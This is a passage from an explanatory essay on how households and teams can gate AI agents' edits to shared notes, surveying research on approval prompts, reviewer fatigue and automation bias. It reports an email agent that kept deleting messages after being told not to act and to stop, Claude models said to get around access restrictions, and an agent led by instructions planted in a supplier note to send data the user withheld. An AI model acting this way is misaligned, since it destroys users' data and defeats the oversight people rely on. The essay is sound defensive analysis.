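The tool had one button that only flagged conflicts and another that also let the AI propose rewrites. Six people, half the participants, always started by flagging, so they saw what a change would affect before letting the AI rewrite anything. All but one of them then made changes only to individual entries. Five others always started with the AI's proposed changes and reviewed those. Tasks took 38% longer than with Canvas, but participants didn't report a significantly higher workload.

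People also trusted the software when it found no conflicts. Canvas detected none in 18 cases, and in nine the participant accepted the result without checking further. With Semantic Commit, five of the 12 participants skipped parts of the list that had no flags. A detector that misses a conflict may therefore make a person less likely to find it. The study didn't score whether the finished lists were correct, so the extra edits show that people were more involved but don't establish that they caught more errors.

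A flag on Tom's reminder would be the best warning the software could give Ana. The flag would come before the merge, while the reminder still exists, and would give her a reason to open the letter. But if she then asked the AI to resolve the conflict, it might delete the reminder to match the new line, which is what her agent did in January anyway. And if Tom had never written a reminder, nothing in the notes would conflict with the false line.

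### The decision and its record

Ana can now accept the proposal, edit it or reject it. Not every agent offers all three options, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found them in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Editing helps when an agent has found the right document but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Ana could change the line to "cover ends on 31 March unless we renew". Rejecting the proposal would leave the household without a useful fact from the letter.

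Ana may not be able to decide straight away, for example if she is on a train and the letter is at home. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists quarantine as one way a system can handle a new entry, alongside adding, merging or rejecting it. A quarantined line would stay out of use until she had seen the letter.

She also needs to decide on each of the dozen edits separately, since one button for all of them would make her accept the insurance line to get the corrected links. An edit's size is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves. The prototype in *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* displays a review of 17 changed files as tiles. According to the caption, a tile's area represents the number of changed lines and not the risk, so the insurance line would get one of the smallest tiles in a display like this.

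When Ana accepts a line, the system records where it came from and that she approved it. Months later, Tom can use this record to go straight to the letter, but the record doesn't make the line any truer. It could also mislead him, because "approved by Ana" looks like confirmation even if she never opened the letter. If Ana added a short note of what she checked, such as "compared with the letter" or "wording only", Tom could judge how far to rely on her approval.

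### What a separate sync adds

After the merge, the shared context contains the false line, but Tom's agent works from his older copy until he syncs. The merge step protects the shared record, and the sync step limits how far a bad merge spreads. If Ana finds the mistake on Friday and Tom syncs on Sundays, she can remove it before his agent reads it.

The sync also gives a second person a chance to review the changes. Tom may remember phoning the insurer last March, a call that Ana's agent has no record of and Ana may have forgotten. If he presses the sync button without reading the changes, he can't use that knowledge, and the step only delays the error.

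*Memorix* (2026), a system for managing what agents remember, has the parts such a step needs. An agent works from a saved selection of files, each fixed at a particular version. When a file changes, the system marks the selection as out of date and notifies the next session that uses it. The selection moves to the new version only after that session accepts the update. A session can be an agent working alone, so Ana and Tom would have to send the notice to a person for this to count as a gate.

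Offices have the same difficulty when people's agents read each other's files. According to *Principles and Mechanics of Sharing AI Skills Across a Team*, a direct link to a colleague's file brings in their improvements automatically, but their edits can also change your agent's behaviour without your noticing. A private copy avoids this but doesn't include later improvements. The essay proposes that an AI review each change to a linked file, list minor changes in a daily digest, and send an email about any that might remove something you rely on. The change to the insurance line warrants an email, but the AI would have to recognise that three or four new words affect whether the house is covered.

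A slow sync delays corrections as well as errors. If Tom syncs on Sunday and Ana removes the false line on Monday, his agent keeps using it for another six days. Corrections should therefore reach people sooner than ordinary updates, with a message asking them to sync immediately.

### Undoing a bad merge

Suppose Ana finds the letter only in March, after the line has spread. Restoring the whole shared context to its December state would erase every good change since then, so it is usually better to reverse only the faulty merge. Git does this by adding a new change that cancels the old one, so the history shows both the mistake and its removal. *Memorix* never overwrites a file when someone edits it, so a project can go back to an earlier set of files by moving a pointer.

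Reversing the merge restores only the old insurance line, because the budget entry and the deletion of Tom's reminder came in separate merges. To find them, Ana needs to know which later changes relied on the false line. *Code as Agent Harness* proposes that agents declare what they read, wrote and assumed in each action. If the agent had listed the insurance note as something it read for both the budget entry and the deletion, software could give Ana a list of changes to check.

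After a rollback of the shared context, everyone has to sync again, because any copy that already has the false line keeps it. A rollback also can't undo anything outside the notes, so if the insurance cover has already lapsed, Ana has to call the insurer.

### An instruction is not a gate

None of these steps protects the record if the agent can merge changes by itself. The easiest way to prevent that seems to be to instruct the agent to ask first. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, relied on such an instruction in February 2026, when she asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email.

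In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, and that it kept going after she told it to stop at 6:01, again at 6:02 and again at 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

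Yue had used the same instruction for weeks on a small "toy" email list, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). By her account, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier part of its context to make room, and her instruction got lost in the process. The cause isn't completely certain, because she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand and wasn't sure she had found them all.

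Whatever the cause, only a sentence in the agent's context protected the emails. Afterwards, the agent apologised and told Yue that it had saved a hard rule in its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. That rule is also just a sentence, stored in the kind of file that agents condense and rewrite.

Yan (2026) cites the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. Yan's alternative is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that checks each request against the user's rules before passing it on. If several rules apply, the proxy applies the strictest, and if none does, it asks the user. The proxy uses a language model to judge what each tool can do from its description. On 100 tools it hadn't seen before, its main label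 matched the human label 90% of the time.

Ana and Tom can protect their notes without a classifier by giving each agent an account that can read the shared context, write to its own working copy and submit proposals, but cannot change the shared context. An agent's attempt to merge then fails even if the agent has lost all its instructions.

The arrangement fails if Ana's agent runs under her login, because it can then approve its own proposals as Ana. She needs to give her approval through something the agent can't operate, and the agent must also be unable to change the settings that define the gate. Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own tests and internal use, covered in The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, describes cases in which Claude models got around access restrictions. The two agents' other channels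 matter too, because Ana's agent could send the false line to Tom's in a message, bypassing the shared notes.

### Approving one exact change

Even an enforced gate can let the wrong change through if the proposal changes after Ana has read it. In the opinion piece *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. He argues that the approval should lapse because the employee agreed to a different purchase. He also wants approvals to expire after a set time and the record to include the version the person saw.

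*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty, 2026) tests a technical way of doing this. A gateway that the agent can't reach stores the exact action and creates the approval card from it. The approver's phone signs a digest, a short code computed from the action's content, and the gateway carries out only the stored action. Any change to the action would change the digest.

Across 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairs from a benchmark of attacks on agents, the design stopped attempts to swap the action after approval, reuse an old approval or stretch one to cover more than it should. Ordinary approvals, which aren't tied to a specific action, allowed these attempts every time. Approval on a second device was not measurably better than a trusted confirmation on the same machine, so Ana might not need her phone. Flooding the approver with requests still worked in 45% to 60% of attempts, but the approver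 was simulated, so this is only a rough indication of how real people would respond.

Git gives every version of the shared notes an identifier computed from its contents, similar to the digest. A merge rule can require that the version being merged is the one Ana approved. If the agent changes a word after she approves it, the identifier changes and she has to look again. Her approval should also lapse if someone edits the shared line before the merge, because the "old text" she saw is then out of date. Each approval should work only once. Otherwise the agent could reuse her December approval to restore the false line after she removes it in March.

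### Who approves

In a household, the person an entry is about, or whoever bears the consequences if it is wrong, should approve it. Tom approves a change to his dental appointments even if Ana's agent read the dentist's letter. He also knows something that Ana doesn't, though that doesn't settle whether a second reviewer usually catches more errors. For joint matters such as the home insurance, both should approve.

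This rule also covers the January tidy-up. When Ana's agent proposes to delete the reminder to renew, the proposal goes to Tom, who wrote the reminder and would phone the insurer. The error is probably easiest to catch at this step, because deleting his own reminder will look odd to Tom, whereas the original line looked harmless to Ana.

*Log 008* (2026), a working note on AI in the home, argues that most assistants treat the household as a single user even though its members have unequal power and don't always consent to the same things. It proposes giving each member a veto and letting people withdraw consent later, and it warns that a dominant member could use the access rules against the others. The note reports no tests, but the risk is easy to see. If Ana set up the system, she can probably also change who approves what, so changing those rules should require approval from both of them.

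Each note or folder needs a named owner, such as the payroll manager for the rules on expenses. Agents can draft a change, gather evidence and look for conflicts, but the owner decides whether to approve it. If a whole team is named as the owner, each member can easily assume that someone else has read the proposal.

**Private entries** shouldn't enter the shared context by default. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* recommends keeping memories private until someone deliberately publishes them, since a shared memory can leak personal information and spread bad entries. Tom's agent may need a record that Ana is busy on Tuesday morning, but the record doesn't need to mention that she is seeing a doctor. The proposal has to stay private too, or Tom will read about the appointment in the review queue. An entry shared by mistake is hard to remove because a normal git rollback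 leaves it in the history.

How to handle **disagreements** depends on what they are about. Ana and Tom can settle a factual one by checking the source. Sometimes two entries conflict even though both are reasonable. *Principles and Mechanics of Sharing AI Skills Across a Team* gives the example of two analysts, one who counts active users over seven days and one who counts them over 30. The essay's approach is to keep both versions in a shared pool and have each person list the ones their own agent should load. This would work for Ana's and Tom's tastes in food, but not for a joint decision such as how much to spend on building work. In that case, the old entry should stay in place, marked as disputed, until they agree.

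If the reviewer may be **absent**, the approval step needs a time limit and a deputy. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* waits up to seven days for an approval, sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after 24. If the time runs out, the options are to escalate or reject, so a missing reply never counts as approval. Keeping the old text isn't always safe, though. If the school changes its closing time while Tom is away, the old note will be wrong until someone approves the new one. The household's software should show agents that a change is pending, and Ana should be able to approve it for Tom.

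The remaining problem is that one person may end up approving everything. *Principles and Mechanics of Sharing AI Skills Across a Team* considers giving one person or a small group the job of reviewing and merging all contributions. This keeps the record consistent, but the essay calls the review overhead "absurd" and says a team that already neglects its documentation is unlikely to find anyone willing to do the job for long. At home, the job tends to fall to whoever already does the paperwork. If Ana reviews all 40 notes, the proposal to delete Tom's reminder goes to her instead of him, and someone else might notice the error only when Tom syncs.

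## Do people catch the errors they are asked to approve?

In recent experiments, reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the harmful requests they saw, depending on what the screen showed them and how many requests they had already reviewed. Most of this evidence concerns outward actions, because that is where people are usually asked for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent systems in production use.

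### Why one number isn't enough

Ana could raise her catch rate to 100% by rejecting every proposal. A catch rate therefore means little without the *false rejection rate*, the share of correct proposals that a reviewer turns down. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of 50% each, without distinguishing correct proposals from incorrect ones.

Suppose Ana's agent sends her 200 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. She catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. She therefore rejects six errors and approves four, but she also rejects 19 correct proposals, so most of her 25 rejections are mistakes. If one of those 19 was the school's new closing time, the notes still have the old time because she rejected the update.

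A catch rate of 60% is realistic. In Yan's comparison of permission designs, people asked to approve each action separately caught 142 of the 238 actions that went beyond the user's request. If 1% of updates are wrong, as in the earlier example, a 60% catch rate gives the household a 67% chance of an error-free record after 100 updates, compared with 37% without review.

An agent may also repeat a proposal that was rejected. Suppose it keeps no record of Ana's refusals and proposes the same false line in three successive tidy-ups. If she has a 60% chance of catching it each time, the probability that she approves it at least once is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. She would probably remember refusing it, but Tom wouldn't know she had if the second proposal went to him.

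The share of requests that people approve doesn't show how many errors they catch. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but if only one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were wrong, so researchers usually plant the errors themselves.

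### When every step looks permitted

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured approvals of both harmful and harmless requests, focusing on harm that a reviewer can't see in a single request. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. While doing this, the agent reads a supplier's note containing an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and requests approval to send that file to the auditor.

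That request would send the auditor exactly the rows that the user wanted to hold back, but nothing about it looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The researchers call this a *cumulative authorization failure*, in which each step looks permitted but the sequence does what the user forbade.

They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each of them judge 12 requests, which makes 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmful. Some of these were cumulative, and in others the request itself gave the harm away, for example by naming a prohibited recipient. Each participant used one of four displays:

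- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- the same prompt with the exact details, such as the file and the recipient
- those details plus the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time
- the same facts as in the log display, arranged around the combined consequence of the agent's steps

In the invoice case, the consequence display quoted the user's restriction and highlighted the relevant log entries. Text just above the buttons stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The display didn't label this a violation of the restriction, so the participant still had to judge whether it was one.

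| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Participants caught 76% of unsafe requests with the fullest display, up from 45% with the simplest. They also wrongly rejected 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%. Because this second increase was much smaller, general suspicion can't explain much of the improvement. Participants took twice as long with the fullest display and found the work more demanding.

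Adding information accounted for most of the improvement, cutting unsafe approvals by 22.5 points. Arranging the facts around the consequence cut them by another 8.3 points, or 7.9 after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios. The 95% credible interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement probably helped, but with 20 people per display, the data can't rule out that it had no effect.

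The consequence display made no visible difference in the most complex cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files.

The even split between harmful and harmless requests also makes the results hard to apply where errors are rarer. If Ana reviewed 1,000 proposals of which 10 were wrong, and did as well as the best group, she would catch seven or eight errors and reject about 140 good changes. I doubt many people would keep rejecting so many good changes. She would probably start approving more readily and then catch fewer errors.

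A merge can do cumulative harm in the same way. The January proposal to delete Tom's reminder looks like ordinary tidying, but it is dangerous in combination with the older note about automatic renewal. A consequence display could show her that this change would leave no reminder to renew the policy, and that the agent's reason is based on a December note, which is based on one letter. That would require a record of where every entry came from.

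Even then, Ana would have a harder time than the participants. The log contained everything they needed to spot the violation, and they could compare it with an explicit instruction. The information Ana needs is in a letter outside the notes, so even the best display could only direct her to it. She may also never have written down that the house must stay insured.

### Displays that make people surer

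Hossain and colleagues showed participants only correct statements of the consequences. They warn that a wrong but confident statement could mislead reviewers, and call for a test of this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how people check the work of a web-browsing agent.

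In one task in the opening study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The researchers then tried different summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps on the right website and still copy the wrong price.

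In the final study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full log and compared it with the plain log. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average with the checklist, compared with 271 with the plain log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the checklist and 72.9% without it, a difference the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. Their published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

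Participants who accepted a wrong answer did feel more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the plain log. The 4.8 was also higher than the average of 4.2 among people who caught an error. There were only 11 of these mistaken acceptances per display, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The green ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so even a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met got a tick. The reason and source in Ana's proposal have the same weakness, because they make the line look checked before anyone has opened the letter.

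### Prompts that hide the effect

Lack of information is a problem outside experiments too. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwritten work and leaked passwords. The burden of reviewing requests contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the approval prompt didn't show what the action would do.

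Short approval prompts can be uninformative. One was a request to run a script called setup.py, which looked routine, but approving it allowed anything the script contained. Longer requests can be unreadable because they pack several commands into one line.

In the 80 cases of automatic approval, users had no warning to overlook. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the prompts. A session can bring hundreds of them, most with little information about the effect, and users switch them off. A bad prompt therefore does harm beyond the one decision, because people learn from it that reading prompts is a waste of time.

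These counts can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because people post about an agent that wiped a drive but seldom about reading a prompt and clicking "no". The reported failures also usually have several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 of them, and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218.

### Habit

Many users recognise approval fatigue in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

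| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The last two rows suggest that people choose where to focus their attention, as well as losing it. That is sensible, but it wouldn't help with the insurance line, because Ana expects her agent to update the notes, and a new line about renewal would seem normal after a letter from the insurer.

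People check less carefully under time pressure. One interviewee, describing a deadline three hours away, said "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has approved 40 edits to insurance notes may trust the agent with them, or may have been tired. The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how careful people are, and I expect respondents to overstate how careful they are a little.

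To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People may do better with their own files than the testers did, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and it did not report how often the testers rejected safe actions. The decline within sessions is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got past 50 prompts may have been the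 fastest clickers.

Still, 17% is very low for people who had seen few prompts in that session, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though the testers may have brought the habit from other work. If Ana caught only 13.6% of wrong proposals, her chance of an error-free record after 100 updates would be 42%, barely better than with no review.

Adding approval requests can do harm if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, safety is highest when the system sends the reviewer only some of the agent's actions, and falls when it sends more. This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment with people, so it can't show where Ana's limit would be.

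Evidence from actual merges is harder to interpret. When a coding agent wants to add its work to a shared project, it submits a pull request, which is a proposal in the sense used here. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code by human programmers in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

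Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have approved more but inspected just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since someone who reads every line of good code has little to comment on. The researchers also did not measure the code's quality, so the agents may have improved. However, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approval should have risen with the date. I think habit is the more likely explanation, though reviewers may also have learned which tasks the agents do well.

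### Rare errors and an agent that is usually right

At the error rate and pace assumed earlier, Ana receives a wrong proposal only about once every five weeks. She therefore gets little practice recognising them and almost no feedback on the ones she misses. Even if she missed every error, the agent would still seem to her to be nearly always right.

People tend to monitor automated systems less closely when the systems seem reliable and other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) call this *automation complacency* in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments that predates today's AI agents by many years. They also describe *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. They found both in experts and novices.

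If Ana is complacent, she won't open the letter. Getting her to open it solves that problem, but if she is also biased, she will still read "due for renewal" to mean what her agent said it means.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

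These readers had the evidence in front of them and were trained to interpret it. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. According to the review, the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to clinics, partly because the AI system was simulated. A household user like Ana may do even worse than these readers, since she isn't trained to read insurance letters.

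Trusting a good agent can be rational. When 99 proposals in 100 are correct, "approve" is the best guess about any one of them. But that guess doesn't account for how serious an error would be. A wrong bin day and a lapsed insurance policy each count as one error in the agent's track record, even though the lapsed policy can do far more harm.

### How far this applies to merges

None of these experiments tested people reviewing changes to household notes. The causes of missed errors probably apply there too, but the percentages may differ because reviewing a merge is a different task from answering a prompt.

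A merge can usually wait, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent in the middle of a task. Ana, for example, can leave a proposal until she is at home with the letter. But a longer wait doesn't guarantee a more careful review. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, while the reviewers commented less.

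Ana can also read merges in batches. Zhong and colleagues recommend this for changes to files, with the agent working on a staged version and the user reviewing the net result at the end. If the agent had deleted the reminder and changed the budget in one session, Ana would see both edits together instead of in separate prompts. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, they left changes that had seemed to them to fit the goal. A user could still reject those changes in the staged version, but they are also the ones most likely to look sensible to a person.

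Some systems don't ask for approval of file changes that people can review later. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can edit files inside the project without a check because the user can inspect the edits through version control, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This works fairly well for code, where a failing program tends to expose a mistake, but no similar failure exposes a false note about insurance.

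People seem more willing to reject a plan than a permission prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan is in ordinary language and the user has opinions about it, so it resembles a change to the notes more than a technical command does. But users may reject a good plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

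The nearest parallel to checking a record is in medicine, where clinicians review notes that software has drafted from speech. The review *For the record* reports that human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is far better than any result in the studies of approval prompts. Errors were common in those drafts, so the reviewers had good reason to look for them, and a clinician normally knows what was said. In simulations, clinicians also spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, while the participants in Hossain and colleagues' study typically decided in well under a minute.

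Like the clinician, Ana can check a note against first-hand knowledge when it records something she said or did, but not when it describes a letter that only her agent has read.

The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. When the agent deletes Tom's reminder, a comparison of the two versions at least shows the deleted words. If Tom had never written a reminder and the agent had read the letter correctly but failed to add one, the comparison would not show Ana that anything was missing.

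## What kinds of friction improve a review?

Friction helps if the extra effort makes the reviewer look at the change or its source. If Ana has to open the insurer's letter before she can approve the line about automatic renewal, she might see the mistake. A second button labeled "Are you sure?" gives her no information about the letter, and she will probably soon click it by habit.

An experiment on writing advice suggests that extra clicks do little to improve a review. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had just drafted. Four were sound and four had planted flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. One group could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. A second group had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 31% accepted all eight.

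### Answering before seeing the suggestion

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Doctors used them, in forms such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs", before anyone applied them to AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with people receiving AI advice. The study is an early one, and its AI was simulated.

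The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had no AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to request it. Each participant tried two designs.

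| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think undid about half of the drop in accuracy caused by the AI's wrong advice. It didn't improve their results across all meals, perhaps because they did worse when the AI was right. In those cases, by a rough calculation from the published averages, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the immediate suggestion and about 67% with a forcing design. A small loss on correct suggestions would matter to Ana, whose agent is right 99 times in 100.

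Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the half who enjoy it more gave the best complete answer (the ingredient and its replacement) 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both halves improved by similar amounts on the ingredient alone, so the difference in benefit is less clear than the headline finding suggests. The people who enjoy thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate suggestions, so in a household, the person who gains most from such a step may be the first to switch it off. The other half rated the two about equally.

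The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Some evidence suggests that order may matter with language models too. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers who came up with ideas before getting help from a model had more original ideas than those who had help from the start. This result is about originality, so it doesn't show that the same order makes reviews more accurate.

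With this method, the software would check the insurance line by showing Ana the letter and asking what it requires, then revealing her agent's version. She could still misread "due for renewal" the same way her agent did. She would also be doing the agent's job, so the method makes sense for only a few entries.

### Giving a reason

Tao and colleagues required a third group of students to write a short reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion. These students accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who made separate decisions without giving reasons. They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% without reasons, a difference that could be chance. In the terms used for Ana's reviews, the catch rate rose from 35% to 59% with no increase in false rejections.

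This is encouraging, but half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than Ana would see. Many of the reasons were also shallow. Students accepted flawed advice because "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. About 16% still accepted all eight. Ana will learn to type "looks fine" if a box accepts that as a reason.

The agent can also use a reviewer's reason for rejecting a proposal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If Ana wrote "wrong, the letter asks us to contact them", her agent would have a reason not to propose the same line at the next tidy-up.

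Another 2026 experiment came close to finding no effect. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered what would happen if the plan's most important step changed. A third did both, and a control group did neither.

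No group did significantly better than the control group at judging the work or avoiding faulty drafts. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their only significant advantage was over the what-if questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions. The raw average accuracy was higher with the assumptions questions, so the experiment gives little support to either kind of question. Participants rated the two kinds together as most helpful, although the combination worked no better, so reviewers' opinions of a step are a poor guide to its value.

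The two experiments' results may differ because they asked people to think about different things. Tao and colleagues asked people for a reason for each decision, while Ghosh and colleagues asked questions about the plan that people could answer without comparing the draft with its source. In separate interviews with 12 people, though, these questions often prompted participants to return to source material they had skipped. A reviewing tool could directly ask people to check the source.

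### Opening the source and retyping a fact

Some evidence suggests that sources help reviewers more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations could make people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources could help them reject the incorrect ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

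The source should therefore be easy to find, so that reviewers spend their effort reading it. If Ana has to search a folder of scans with names like "IMG_2041", she will often give up and trust the summary.

Software can keep the approve button inactive until she has opened the letter, but opening it doesn't show that she has read it. Asking her to type the key fact would help, as long as she takes it from the letter. If the proposed line is on the screen, she can copy "renews automatically" from it and repeat her agent's error. So the line should stay hidden while she answers a neutral question, such as "What does the letter ask us to do before 31 March?" None of the experiments above tested retyping, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

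The method has little to offer when there is no document to open, as with a preference that Tom mentioned to his agent.

### Waiting periods and scheduled batches

In Buçinca and colleagues' waiting design, people could use the 30 seconds to study the photograph and form their own answer. A countdown next to a proposal that Ana has already read gives her nothing to do, and she may look at another screen until it ends. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews research on delay and reports that moderate friction worked best in one line of work, where too little left people skimming and too much was a needless burden. It also cites evidence that very short waits can make people rush and make more errors.

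A wait of a day or two works differently, because it gives new information time to arrive. Tom might mention his call to the insurer over dinner. The delay doesn't require Ana to concentrate, but it helps only if somebody hears about the proposal in the meantime.

Scheduled batches let the reviewer choose a time when they can concentrate. *Emit & Compound*, a consultant's guide for small businesses, describes one such routine. Staff and AI tools add entries to a shared list and mark each as a status (something that happened) or a claim (something that should change how people work). One person spends ten minutes a week approving, editing or rejecting the claims, which have no authority before this review. According to the guide, new reviewers should expect to reject about half of them, including vague advice like "be more careful with numbers" and lessons from one-off incidents.

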